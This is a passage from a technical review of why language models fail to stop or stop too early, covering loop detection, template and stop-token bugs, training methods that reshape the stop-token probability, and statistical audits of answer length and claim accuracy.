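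The open-weight models looped despite a repetition penalty of 1.1. The penalty acts on individual tokens, so a model can avoid it by repeating the same thought in different words. Duan and colleagues didn't run the models without the penalty, so the experiment can't show whether it made loops more or less common.

They also built a detector that uses the model's internal activations to predict loops. Across eight models, it caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before the wording repeated, usually more than 1,300 tokens in advance. It also raised false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal outputs. If only 5% of outputs looped, a detector that caught 75% of loops and had a 30% false alarm rate would be correct in only about one of every nine alarms.

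Most looping models could still finish when prompted to. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B ended its reasoning in 80% of statement loops after the software inserted an instruction to conclude, and in 88% when the software inserted it at the detector's early warning.

### Software faults that prevent stopping

A mistake in the software that runs a model can also make the model appear unable to stop. Sebastian Raschka, a machine learning researcher, describes several such mistakes in a guide to repetition loops.

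Chat models rely on a template, a fixed format that marks where each turn begins and ends. If the marker that starts the assistant's turn is missing, or the software uses the wrong end-of-turn token, the model may write both sides of the conversation indefinitely. If a model writes the user's next question, it therefore makes sense to check the template before attributing the problem to training.

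The software may also miss a valid ending. Some applications stop at a chosen phrase instead of a single stop token. If the phrase spans several tokens and the program checks only the latest one, it will never find a match. A program may also mistakenly leave the newest token out of the model's next input, which can make the model produce the same token again.

Raschka recommends logging the tokens the model produces and checking them against the stop settings. If the log contains the correct end-of-turn token but the text continues, the software is at fault. If the token never appears, the cause could be the template, the model or a sampling setting, such as a repetition penalty that counts end-of-turn markers from earlier messages.

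### Why length doesn't reveal the cause

Developers seldom publish the token-level penalties they use in training, so a model's verbosity is not evidence that such a penalty caused it. A reward model that favours long answers can also make a model verbose, as can dividing by answer length in reinforcement learning. Output length also depends on the effort setting. In Du and colleagues' test, GPT-5.5's average output nearly tripled from medium to extra high effort.

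Comparing successive versions of a model doesn't isolate the cause either. Claude Opus 4.7 used about a quarter as many tokens as Opus 4.6 at similar accuracy, but the benchmark results don't show what changed in training. Even a published penalty may not explain the length of a model's outputs, since developers can combine it with a separate penalty on long outputs, as Xiaomi did.

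## Methods for training a model to stop at the right point

A model should stop when the expected value of the next stretch of text is no longer positive. That point depends on the question and on how much of it the model can answer correctly, so no single length suits every answer. Researchers have tried to get models to stop there by changing ordinary training, rewarding the stop token and ending the text from outside the model. Some of these methods remove more errors than correct content. Each still makes the model stop too early on some questions, needs a way to check answers, or relies on the model's imperfect estimate of when its answer is complete.

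### What the right point depends on

For a list of factual claims, the earlier arithmetic gives the rule: the model should stop when its next claim is too likely to be false to be worth the penalty. In a reasoning problem, the model already has a tentative answer, and more reasoning can either repair or spoil it:

value of more reasoning = chance of turning a wrong answer right − chance of turning a right answer wrong − cost of the extra tokens

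Suppose another 1,000 tokens would correct 10% of wrong answers and make 5% of right ones wrong. If the current answer has a 60% chance of being right, continuing gains 4 percentage points and loses 3, so it is worthwhile if the token penalty is small. At 80%, continuing gains 2 points and loses 4, so the model should stop. A trainer therefore needs to estimate how good the current answer is, which can't be done from its length. For factual writing, a checklist of required points can partly help with this estimate, as in Wang and colleagues' rewards for coverage.

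### Why a constant cost per token cuts answers short

The simplest way to discourage long answers is to subtract a fixed amount for every token. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Tokens Matter*, show why this stops reasoning too soon. They assume that accuracy rises with length and then levels off, and that training maximises

score = accuracy at length L − cost per token × L

Extra tokens raise the score until the gain in accuracy per token falls to the penalty per token. The gain is zero once accuracy levels off, so with any positive penalty, the best length under this score always comes before accuracy reaches its maximum.

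The loss is largest on hard questions. The table shows three invented questions on which accuracy rises to 80% along curves of the same shape, but at different speeds. The penalty is 10 percentage points per 1,000 tokens.

| Accuracy levels off at | Best length under the cost | Accuracy at that length | Accuracy if every answer has 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 940 tokens | 79.7% | 80% |
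| 4,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 75% | 75% |
| 8,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 60% | 49% |

A constant per-token penalty allows more text for harder questions, though not enough. A fixed target of 3,000 tokens makes the answer to the easy question too long and does even worse than the constant penalty on the hard one. Stopping early is right if the penalty reflects what tokens really cost the user, but it is a mistake if the trainer chose the penalty only to make the model less wordy.

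Liu and colleagues' alternative, BINGO, uses a separate program to label each token as significant, such as a number or a key step, or insignificant, such as a linking word. The reward always discourages insignificant tokens. In wrong answers, it encourages significant tokens while accuracy is improving during training, then discourages them once accuracy flattens. According to their derivation, however, the final penalty again favours stopping while a longer answer would still improve accuracy. Any advantage over a constant penalty of the same final size must come from what the model learns during the earlier phase.

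On MATH500, the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached 81.4% accuracy with 2,771 tokens per answer after PPO training without a length reward. Adding a reward that penalised length in every answer alike cut the length to 991 tokens but lowered accuracy to 74.4%. With BINGO, the model reached 82.2% accuracy with 894 tokens.

Labelling tokens as significant or insignificant may not matter much. In a test without the changing reward, penalising only insignificant tokens gave 81.4% accuracy with 1,734 tokens, and dropping the distinction gave 79.8% with 1,666. BINGO also needs problems with known answers. It uses average accuracy over a whole training batch to decide when to start discouraging length, so it puts the same pressure on a question the model is still learning to solve as on one it has mastered.

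### Training captions that describe more than the model can see

In image captioning, a model's tendency to stop may indicate how much it has left to describe. Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024), in *Less is More*, argue that overly detailed training data weakens this tendency. They studied LLaVA, which answers questions about images and learned partly from long captions that language models had compiled from several sets of annotations. One caption describes a skateboarder and then two benches, one further back in the park. If LLaVA can't detect the second bench, imitating the caption teaches it to keep writing after it has described everything it can detect. As training went on, LLaVA gave the stop token a lower probability even where the training texts ended.

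Yue and colleagues then examined what stopping depends on. They kept a caption's length the same, changed the other information available to LLaVA-1.5, and measured its probability of stopping after each sentence. Adding noise to the image, which left less to describe, raised the probability. Adding a second, unrelated image or hiding the first 30 tokens of the caption lowered it.

Yue and colleagues also measured which parts of the input most affected each prediction. For an ordinary word near the end of a caption, the current sentence mattered about as much as all the earlier ones together. For the stop token, the earlier sentences mattered most. They conclude that the model compares the whole caption with the image and becomes more likely to stop as the caption covers more of the image. This comparison can still fail, because the model may detect an object that isn't there.

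Ordinary training interferes with this comparison at every point where the example caption continues. It raises the probability of the next word at the expense of all other tokens, including the stop token, even if the model had already described everything it could see. Yue and colleagues' remedy, Selective EOS Supervision, removes the stop token from the softmax at those positions:

probability of the next word = exp(score of the word) / sum of exp(score) over all tokens except the stop token

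Where the caption ends, the usual softmax applies, so the model still learns to stop there.

In the earlier example, "It" competed with the stop token. If the training text continues with "It", the usual loss lowers the stop token's score in proportion to its 24% probability, while the modified loss does not change that score. The stopping probability still falls because the score of "It" rises, but in a small training step it falls only about a sixth as much as under the usual loss.

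The table shows the effect of briefly retraining four models with this loss. The first used LLaVA's full set of 150,000 training examples, and the others used 23,000 detailed captions.

| Model | Caption length | Captions with an invented object | Share of objects invented | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 100.6 → 76.2 | 50.0% → 36.8% | 15.4% → 11.3% | 77.1% → 74.3% |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 100.9 → 85.1 | 47.2% → 36.8% | 13.0% → 11.4% | 77.3% → 75.3% |
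| LLaVA 7B | 57.8 → 39.9 | 35.4% → 27.0% | 13.8% → 13.2% | 64.8% → 57.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 7B | 87.2 → 62.2 | 38.0% → 27.0% | 11.1% → 9.8% | 66.3% → 66.6% |

For LLaVA-1.5 7B, hallucination fell by 26% at the caption level and 27% at the object level. A rough calculation from the recall and hallucination scores suggests that, for every 100 objects in the reference captions, the model made about 3 fewer correct mentions and 4 to 5 fewer false ones. About 60% of the lost mentions were therefore false, compared with 15% of the original mentions.

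Yue and colleagues also tried shortening the captions by keeping only the first part of each one or by adjusting the stop token's score as the model wrote. These methods worked less well because each either removed fewer hallucinations or lost more correct objects. Retraining with the usual loss left hallucination near its original level, so the extra training alone doesn't explain the improvement.

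The method's main weakness is that it does little to correct a premature stop, because the modified loss never directly lowers the stop token's score. The older LLaVA model lost almost 8 points of recall, while the proportion of the objects it mentioned that were invented barely changed, so it was probably stopping too early. When Yue and colleagues trained this model from an earlier stage, an equal mix of the modified and usual losses gave a recall of 57.5%, compared with 55.9% for the modified loss alone and 64.8% for the usual loss alone.

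### Removing the training examples that discourage stopping

Trainers can also keep the usual loss and remove the examples that most discourage stopping. Yue and colleagues used an already trained model to calculate a score for each example:

harm score = log(stopping probability where the text ends) − sum of log(1 − stopping probability) wherever the text continues

An example gets a high score if it continues where the model would have stopped and ends where the model already predicts an ending. Such an example teaches the model a lot about continuing but little about when to stop.

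| Examples removed | Average training length | Caption length | Captions with an invented object | Object recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 178.3 | 57.8 | 35.4% | 64.8% |
| 10% with the highest scores | 171.7 | 63.7 | 35.4% | 64.5% |
| 20% with the highest scores | 168.2 | 45.5 | 27.0% | 58.9% |
| 30% with the highest scores | 166.7 | 49.2 | 29.4% | 58.0% |
| Random 20% | 178.2 | 68.9 | 35.5% | 61.9% |
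| 20% with the lowest scores | 176.8 | 100.6 | 46.6% | 68.6% |

Removing the lowest-scoring examples nearly doubled caption length but hardly changed the length of the training texts. This is strong evidence that the stop-token signal in the data affects length separately from the average length of the examples. The benefit of removing the most harmful examples is less certain. The 10% filter didn't help, and removing examples at random lengthened captions by about 11, nearly as much as the 20% filter shortened them.

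Yue and colleagues tested both methods only on models that describe images. Such a model can compare its text with the image, whereas a model writing a biography from memory has only its own uncertain recall of the facts.

### A loss that starts after 64 tokens

Zhang and colleagues' repair, which placed the whole reward on the stop token, let the quality of the answer determine the size of that reward. A more direct approach is to raise the stopping probability itself. In November 2026, Abbas, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Conciseness Adaptation*, did this for a medical model that wrote too much for busy clinicians. They couldn't train on the number of tokens directly, because a tiny change in the weights usually leaves that number unchanged and so gives training no direction. The stopping probability changes smoothly, so they used this loss instead:

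stopping loss = average of −log(stopping probability) over the answer's positions after the 64th

total loss = usual loss + w × stopping loss

The weight w sets the strength of the pressure. Abbas and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 8,000 medical examples and tested its accuracy on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

| Weight w | Average length in tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 256.0 | 40.8% |
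| 0.25 | 69.7 | 44.0% |
| 0.5 | 66.2 | 31.9% |
| 1 | 65.2 | 4.6% |

The lightest pressure shortened answers by 73% and raised accuracy by 3.2 points. But most answers from ordinary training were probably truncated, because their average length of 256.0 tokens equals the length at which the software cut off a sample answer before it named a diagnosis. (The setup description gives a different limit, 128 tokens.) Some of the gain in accuracy may therefore come from the shorter answers being finished. The gain is also small enough that it could be chance, since the study made one training run for each weight.

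Abbas and colleagues conclude that the model learned when to stop, but the figures fit at least as well with a cruder rule of stopping at any position after the 64th token with a fixed probability. The loss favours stopping at every one of these positions, even in the middle of a sentence. If the training text has one obvious next word and both losses count equally at each position, apart from the weight w, the total loss is lowest when the stopping probability is w/(1 + w), which is 20%, 33% and 50% for the three weights. A model that stopped with these probabilities would write on average 4, 2 and 1 tokens past the 64th.

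The actual averages are 5.7, 2.2 and 1.2 tokens past it. This match suggests that the model learned to stop near token 64 whether or not it had finished its argument. The evidence is only suggestive because the software always picked the most likely token and the two losses cover different positions. At the highest weight, many responses contained only one or two tokens, and accuracy fell far below the 25% that guessing among four options would give.

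### Rewarding a stop after a correct answer

Stopping as soon as the answer is correct seems a better target than stopping after a set number of tokens. In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (September 2026), Yin, Zhao and colleagues found that rewarding this directly had a drawback. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems by distillation, using as the teacher a copy of the student that had also seen the correct solution, and updated the teacher after every training step. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose from 19.5% to 65.8%, but its average output grew from 3,922 to 19,046 tokens.

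They then compared two ways of shortening the output. In the first, the model rewrote its own solutions without unnecessary detours. Training kept a rewrite only if it was shorter, ended normally and gave the correct answer. In the second, a program cut each correct solution immediately after its final answer, and training added this loss:

stopping loss = 1 − stopping probability immediately after the answer

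| Training | 8B accuracy | 8B tokens | 4B accuracy | 4B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation alone | 65.8% | 19,046 | 60.0% | 19,360 |
| With concise rewrites | 66.0% | 17,561 | 61.9% | 17,265 |
| With a reward for stopping | 61.1% | 16,067 | 32.7% | 7,169 |

Rewarding models for stopping after a correct answer shortened the larger model's output by 16% and lowered its accuracy by almost 5 points. It shortened the smaller model's output by nearly two thirds and cut its accuracy by almost half. This is probably because the models can't reliably tell correct answers from wrong ones, so they also learn to stop after wrong answers, when they should have checked their work. A concise rewrite instead changes the reasoning that leads to the answer.

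Yin and colleagues measured stopping probabilities, and the results fit this explanation. They took a fixed set of wrong solutions and calculated how likely the 8-billion-parameter model was to stop at the end of each. During training with concise rewrites, which produced the better model, the average probability of stopping fell from 92.6% to 26.3%. At points in stored solutions where reconsideration began, the probability of the word that signalled it, such as "Wait", rose from 30.1% to 77.0%. These measurements don't cover the model rewarded for stopping, so the explanation for its lower accuracy remains an inference.

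Delaying the stop isn't enough by itself to improve accuracy much. Yin and colleagues took a model trained by an older method and made it continue to 16,384 tokens by adding "Wait" whenever it tried to finish. Its accuracy rose only from 30.4% to 30.8%.

Yin and colleagues tried seven weights for the concise rewrites in the 8-billion-parameter model, and four produced longer outputs than distillation alone. Adding the rewrites also lengthened the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average output from 12,600 to 19,504 tokens. Training on rewrites without distillation reduced the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 2.4%. The comparison between rewrites and the stopping reward may also favour rewrites, because Yin and colleagues report results for only one version of the reward. Both methods need a program that can verify the answer.

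### Separate credit for each stretch of reasoning

When a model finds the right answer and then abandons it, some of its reasoning was useful and some was harmful, but ordinary GRPO penalises all of it equally. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, July 2026) proposes a method called DASH that treats the useful and harmful stretches separately. (Spataru and colleagues' 2024 study of biographies has the same main title.) A program finds each place where the model commits to an answer, for example by writing "the answer is 36", and compares that answer with the known solution. The text between two such places forms a segment.

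A segment that leads to a correct answer receives positive credit, which shrinks each time the model merely confirms the answer again. A segment that leads to a wrong answer receives a penalty that grows from its first token to its last:

credit for a correct segment = the larger of g^k and a minimum

penalty at a token in a wrong segment = the smaller of 1 + 3 × (share of the segment already written) and 3

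Here k is the number of correct segments immediately before this one, and g is below 1. Both results multiply the size of the answer's advantage. Lee and colleagues don't give the value of g, so the example assumes that g is 0.5 and the minimum is below 0.25. The correct answer is 36, but the solution ends with 38, so the whole solution has an advantage of −1.

| Tokens | What the model does | GRPO | DASH |
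|---|---|---|---|
| 1–400 | Works towards a first answer, 35 | −1 | +0.1 |
| 401–600 | Corrects it to 36 | −1 | +1 |
| 601–800 | Checks and gets 36 again | −1 | +0.5 |
| 801–900 | Checks once more and gets 36 | −1 | +0.25 |
| 901–1,300 | Changes the answer to 38 | −1 | −1, growing to −3 |

The first 400 tokens receive slight credit because the solution later reaches the right answer, and they would receive none if it didn't. The penalty reaches its limit of −3 about two thirds of the way through the last segment.

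The method also gives the whole solution a slightly higher reward than one that was never right. This bonus shrinks as the share of text after the last correct answer grows. In the example, 400 of the 1,300 tokens come after that answer, so the solution gets about 69% of the bonus.

These weights discourage the model from moving away from the right answer after token 900, but they don't directly reward it for stopping there. They never penalize repeated checks that confirm the right answer, so training can still encourage unnecessary checks. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems.

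| Training | Average accuracy | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.65% | 46.1% |
| GRPO | 56.95% | 45.4% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.48% | 47.2% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.13% | 50.3% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.45% | 47.5% |

The combination with Dr. GRPO had the best average but did worse than Dr. GRPO alone on AIME 2025. It changed the length of the answers by only 0.03%. The model abandoned an approach 41% less often and wrote more remarks such as "that can't be right", so it seems to have used about the same amount of text differently. The gains over ordinary GRPO were larger in two other models, at 1.5 and 4.1 points.

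The evidence for the growing penalty is mixed. With GRPO, removing it lowered average accuracy from 57.5% to 55.3%. But the version with the best average accuracy used Dr. GRPO without the penalty, which Lee and colleagues turned off because they thought Dr. GRPO already put enough pressure on length.

DASH needs a known solution and intermediate answers that a program can recognise. Mathematics problems often have both. A biography has no single answer that the model could reach and then abandon, so a trainer would need to check each claim and decide which omissions matter.

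### Answers that reach the length limit

Developers also have to decide how training should treat answers cut off at the length limit. Counting every truncated answer as wrong may discourage sound reasoning that only needed more room. DAPO, a version of GRPO that Yu, Zhang and colleagues published in 2025, offers two remedies, the first of which is to leave truncated answers out of the loss. In tests on AIME 2024, adding this filter to ordinary GRPO raised accuracy from 30% to 36%.

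The second remedy is a penalty that starts before the limit and grows steadily. With a limit of 20,480 tokens and a warning zone covering the last 4,096, the penalty is

0 up to 16,384 tokens

(length − 16,384) / 4,096 from there to 20,480 tokens

1 for an answer that exceeds the limit

A correct answer normally earns 1 point, but one with 18,432 tokens would earn 0.5 after the penalty. The gradual penalty signals to the model that it is nearing the length limit, whereas a sudden one scores an answer just under the limit very differently from one just over it.

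Leaving truncated answers out of the loss avoids penalizing unfinished reasoning, but it also means that a model isn't penalized for looping until it reaches the limit. The gradual penalty discourages loops, but it applies the same threshold to every question, so it may cut short the answer to a problem that needs 20,000 tokens. It also does nothing about a rambling answer that takes 10,000 tokens when 500 would be enough.

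### Stopping rules that leave the weights unchanged

Software can also end the reasoning while the model is writing. ThinkBrake, which Song, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkBrake*, developed for reasoning models, checks at the end of each sentence whether the token that ends the reasoning is nearly as likely as the best alternative. It ends the reasoning when

log(probability of the best alternative / probability of ending) ≤ threshold

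With their usual threshold of 0.1, the ending must be at least 90% as likely as the alternative. If "Wait" has a probability of 40%, the software ends the reasoning when the ending has a probability of 37%, but not 30%. Song and colleagues prove that, under greedy search at a temperature of 1, this is equivalent to adding 0.1 to the ending's logit after each sentence, which is the opposite of penalizing the end-of-reasoning token as the model writes.

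To estimate how much a perfect stopping rule could help, Song and colleagues forced Qwen3-4B-Thinking to answer after every sentence of its reasoning and kept the best stopping point. Average accuracy on mathematics and tool use rose by 8 points, with 72% fewer reasoning tokens. These gains are an upper limit because choosing the best stopping point requires knowing the right answer. Picking the best of many attempts also inflates accuracy, as in Guan and colleagues' test.

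The table shows average results for ThinkBrake on six sets of mathematics and science questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Change in reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 83.7% → 79.7% | −26.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 77.3% → 77.4% | −18.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.7% → 82.0% | −15.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.4% → 82.6% | −8.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 64.9% → 63.2% | −30.0% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 72.8% → 72.7% | −13.5% |

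Four of the six models kept their accuracy. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy fell most on the hardest problems, from 77.1% to 67.2% on AIME 2024 and from 76.2% to 62.8% on AIME 2025. Song and colleagues had chosen the threshold using this same model on other mathematics problems, where the threshold reduced errors. A threshold that works on one set of questions can therefore make a model stop too early on a harder set. On tool use, the same model's accuracy rose from 84.3% to 86.6% with 23% fewer reasoning tokens.

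ThinkBrake needs no verifier, but it relies on the model's own probability of ending, which training may have shifted. If a penalty on certain phrases had also lowered the ending's logit by 0.5 relative to its competitors, ThinkBrake's threshold would have to rise by 0.5, to 0.6, for it to stop at the same points as before. If a developer kept the old threshold, the model would reason for longer.

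## How to audit a change in stopping

A developer can test the three links on one model by comparing it before and after a penalty. The audit measures how likely each version is to stop at the same points in the same texts, how long its answers are, and how many of the added claims are true. Researchers have published methods for each measurement, but combining them into one audit is a proposal.

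### Stopping probabilities on fixed texts

A penalised model may write longer answers because it has become less likely to stop at a given point, or because it writes different sentences that leave more to add. To separate the two, an auditor can give the penalised and unpenalised versions the same question and finished answer, and record each version's probability of stopping at the end of each sentence. Neither version writes anything during the test, so differences in wording can't affect the result.

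*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) used a comparison like this to study how chat training changes a model. At each position in the chat model's answer, it checked how highly the untrained base model ranked the token that the chat model had chosen. *WavAlign* (2026), a study of spoken dialogue models, measures the change in each token's probability on a fixed text:

change = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

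In both studies, the trained model wrote the fixed texts. An audit of stopping should also include texts by the original model. For example, the original model might stop after the fourth sentence of its own answers with probability 0.6, and the penalised model with probability 0.3. Testing each model on the other's answers shows whether the difference comes from the text before the stopping point, from how each model responds to the same text, or from both.

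| Answer written by | Model tested | Result if only the stopping decision changed | Result if only the writing changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Original | Penalised | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Penalised | Original | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Penalised | Penalised | 0.3 | 0.3 |

To audit a writing-time penalty, the auditor has to apply it to the logits at each position in the fixed text. The auditor should also add up the probabilities of every token that can end the answer. In one distillation run that Yang and colleagues studied, the model switched from one stop token to another during training, which would look like a collapse in stopping to someone tracking only the original stop token.

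Lai, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran the closest published test of the first link in *TD-DPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for therapeutic conversations with autistic children, in which the model should not affirm a child's wrong answer or follow an attempt to change the subject. They used pairs of preferred and rejected replies that differed by small edits. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training, gives every token in both replies equal weight. Their method, TD-DPO, worked best when it doubled the weight of the edited tokens in the rejected reply and halved the weight of the tokens the two replies shared.

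Lai and colleagues then measured the stopping probability at the end of a fixed reference reply. It was much lower after DPO than before preference training, but barely changed after TD-DPO. The lengths of the models' own replies followed the same pattern.

| Training | Average reply in tokens | Replies of 30 tokens or more | Repeated four-token sequences | Replies without the unwanted behaviour |
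|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.5 | 2.2% | 1.0% | 58% |
| DPO | 17.8 | 10.4% | 4.1% | 87% |
| TD-DPO | 7.8 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 92% |

A lower stopping probability and longer replies appeared together when training covered the whole reply, but not when it concentrated on the unwanted span. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the suspicion about targeted penalties were right. TD-DPO's weighting may explain part of the result. It halves the weight of shared tokens only in the rejected reply, so if both replies end with a stop token, the push towards stopping from the preferred reply is stronger than the push against it from the rejected one.

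Focusing on particular tokens doesn't always prevent a drop in the stopping probability. OTPO, which weights tokens by matching similar parts of the two replies, also lowered it, and its replies averaged 16.0 tokens. The replies in all these tests were very short, and Lai and colleagues did not measure whether the added text was factually accurate.

An average stopping probability can hide a change. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared the stop token's probability at the ends of preferred and rejected answers. One training method distinguished less between the two than DPO did, although it gave the stop token more extreme probabilities. Its outputs were also significantly longer. An auditor should therefore report stopping probabilities separately for sentence ends where the answer is complete and those where it isn't. If a penalty makes stopping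 less likely in the middle of an answer and more likely at the end, as the squeezing effect predicts, the two changes could cancel in the average.

### Answer lengths when some answers are cut off

Stopping probabilities on fixed texts can't replace a measurement of length. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* multiplies the probabilities of continuing within each run before averaging over runs. Averaging the stopping probabilities first gives a different result. If half of a model's answers have a stopping probability of 0.1 after each sentence and the other half 0.3, the two halves average 10 and 3.3 sentences, or 6.7 overall. The average probability of 0.2 would give only 5.

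The auditor therefore needs to generate answers with both versions and compare their lengths, including those of truncated answers. Suppose five answers would have 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,200 tokens without the penalty, the penalty doubles every length, and the software cuts answers off at 1,000 tokens.

| Method | Mean before | Mean after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| True lengths | 640 | 1,280 | 100% |
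| Drop the truncated answers | 500 | 600 | 20% |
| Count them as complete at 1,000 tokens | 600 | 840 | 40% |

Dropping truncated answers hides even more of the rise than counting them as complete, because it removes the longest answers, which are more common after the penalty.

A survival curve instead shows the share of answers still unfinished at each length. In this example, 20% of answers are unfinished at 1,000 tokens before the penalty and 60% after it. The median rises from 600 tokens to more than 1,000. The curve can't recover the true mean of 1,280, because the data contain no information about lengths beyond the limit. The area under the curve up to 1,000 tokens is the average number of tokens used within the limit, which is 600 before the penalty and 840 after it. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* uses this average to estimate the cost of running a model. The average is valid as long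 as the auditor doesn't present it as the average length of a finished answer.

When the limit varies between answers, the auditor can use the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method in medical statistics. Nagpal (2025), in *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*, applies it to language models, whose prompt and answer often share one context window, so a long prompt leaves less room for the answer. At every length where at least one answer ends, the method calculates

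share that continues = 1 − (answers that end here / answers still in progress just before)

Multiplying the shares of unfinished answers that continue past each length gives the survival curve. Suppose one answer ends at 200 tokens, another is cut off by its token limit at 300, and two more end at 400 and 800. At 200 tokens, one of the four answers ends, which leaves 75%. At 400 tokens, one of the two answers still in progress ends, which halves the curve to 37.5%. Counting the truncated answer as complete would give 25% at 400 tokens.

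Nagpal tested the method on chatbot conversations of known length by limiting the prompt and answer together to 512 tokens. In the test set, the true share of answers shorter than 256 tokens was 49.1%. The Kaplan-Meier estimate was 46.6%. Counting truncated answers as complete gave 59.8%, and dropping them gave 65.3%.

The estimator assumes that an answer's output limit is unrelated to how long the answer would have been. *A Naive Bayes machine learning approach to risk prediction* (2014), which uses the method on health records, warns of bias when this assumption fails. The assumption would fail here if long prompts also needed long answers. Giving every answer the same generous output limit avoids the problem.

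The auditor should also report the share of truncated answers separately, because a change in that share can account for most of a change in average length. In *GlyphBench* (2026), reinforcement learning reduced average output on a set of reasoning problems from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700, and truncation from 22.55% to 6.54%. If every truncated answer used the full limit of about 32,000 tokens, the finished answers averaged roughly 6,000 tokens both before and after, and nearly all of the drop would come from fewer answers reaching the limit.

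Truncation can also distort accuracy. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* tested ten models on mathematics questions with a limit of 4,096 tokens, collecting 13,870 answers from each. Among finished answers, Qwen3.5-9B got 97.7% right and Qwen3-14B got 88.2%. But Qwen3.5-9B failed to finish 1,350 answers, while Qwen3-14B failed to finish 130. Out of all answers, Qwen3.5-9B got 88.2% right and Qwen3-14B got 87.3%, a difference of less than one point.

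### The accuracy of the added claims

Average precision can make added text look more reliable than it is. Suppose an average answer contains 20 claims at 92% precision before a penalty and 30 claims at 88% after it. True claims rise from 18.4 to 26.4, and false claims rise from 1.6 to 3.6.

accuracy of the net addition = (26.4 − 18.4) / (30 − 20) = 80%

Precision has fallen by only 4 percentage points, but one in five of the net additional claims is false.

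This calculation gives only the net change. If the penalty also removed one false claim from the original material, the model must have added 11 claims, of which only 8 (73%) were true. An auditor should therefore match the claims in the two sets of answers and sort them into kept, removed and new. When the total hardly changes, as in the experiment that rewarded models for repairing false claims, the ratio is meaningless, and the auditor should report the numbers of true and false claims instead.

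A precision score also needs a check on coverage, because an answer that makes only two claims, both true, scores 100% however much it leaves out. The auditor can write a checklist of required points for each question before seeing any answers, then count how many each answer contains. Refusals need a separate count, especially if the scoring program treats an answer without claims as correct.

### Forced stops and forced continuations

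Comparing the original and penalised models at the same two lengths shows whether a change in accuracy comes from where the answers end or from what the models write before that point. If the original model usually ends after 20 claims and the penalised one after 30, the auditor can cut the penalised model's answers at 20 claims and make the original model continue to 30.

| Case | Model | Accuracy of claims 1–20 | Accuracy of claims 21–30 |
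|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 92% | 80% |
| A | Penalised | 92% | 80% |
| B | Original | 92% | 80% |
| B | Penalised | 96% | 72% |

The penalised model's overall precision is 88% in both cases. In case A, the penalty changed only the stopping point, and the original model would have made just as many errors if it had continued. In case B, the penalty improved the early claims, but the later ones are worse than those of the original model. A developer could keep the benefit in case B by restoring the earlier stopping point.

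In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) studied the image model LLaVA-1.5-7B and versions given preference training to reduce invented objects. Lee made the original model stop earlier by raising the stop token's logit until the share of objects it found in the images fell to that of each trained version. Lee also lowered the logit in the trained versions to make them write more. Three versions had large enough changes for a reliable comparison.

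| Version | Share of object mentions invented | Object recall | Reduction reproduced by an early stop at equal recall | Reduction reproduced at equal length | Lost recall regained by writing more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4% | 80.5% | | | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 61% | 0% | 2% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 86% | 22% | 4% |

Stopping the original model early reproduced most of the reduction in invented objects. But the trained versions didn't seem to have simply learned to stop sooner, since their captions were still 75 to 93 words long, compared with 90 for the original. When Lee made them continue, 94% to 96% of the added object mentions repeated objects already in the caption. The original model's captions of the same images named about half of the objects that the trained versions had missed. It took both tests to show that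 training had changed which objects the models mentioned and that writing more didn't bring the missing ones back.

An auditor should count each distinct claim once. Otherwise, a model that repeats one true claim ten times would appear to have made ten true claims.

Under greedy search, forcing a model to stop earlier by raising the stop token's logit leaves the words before the new ending unchanged, so Lee could find the result of every positive adjustment from a single generation. Lee chose each adjustment on half of the images and tested it on the other half, so that the match in recall would not depend on luck. To force a model to continue, it is better to lower the logit than to block the stop token entirely, because blocking it made the captioning models described earlier incoherent. Lee's figures for continued captions cover only settings at which fewer than 5% reached the length limit.

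With reasoning models, an auditor can interrupt two runs after the same number of tokens and require an answer from each. *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tested an instruction that told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritise an early usable answer. After 512 tokens, accuracy was 63.5% with the instruction and 59.7% without it. By then, 31.9% of runs with the instruction had already finished correctly, compared with 18.2% without it. When neither run had finished, the instruction still raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points, so it improved the unfinished reasoning as well as making the model finish sooner.

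Comparing only unfinished runs can mislead at longer lengths. After 8,192 tokens, only 18.7% of Qwen3-14B's runs on a set of difficult science questions were unfinished, and these probably involved harder questions than the rest. Carlon and colleagues therefore report results for all runs alongside those for unfinished ones.

### Answers of equal length and text after the answer

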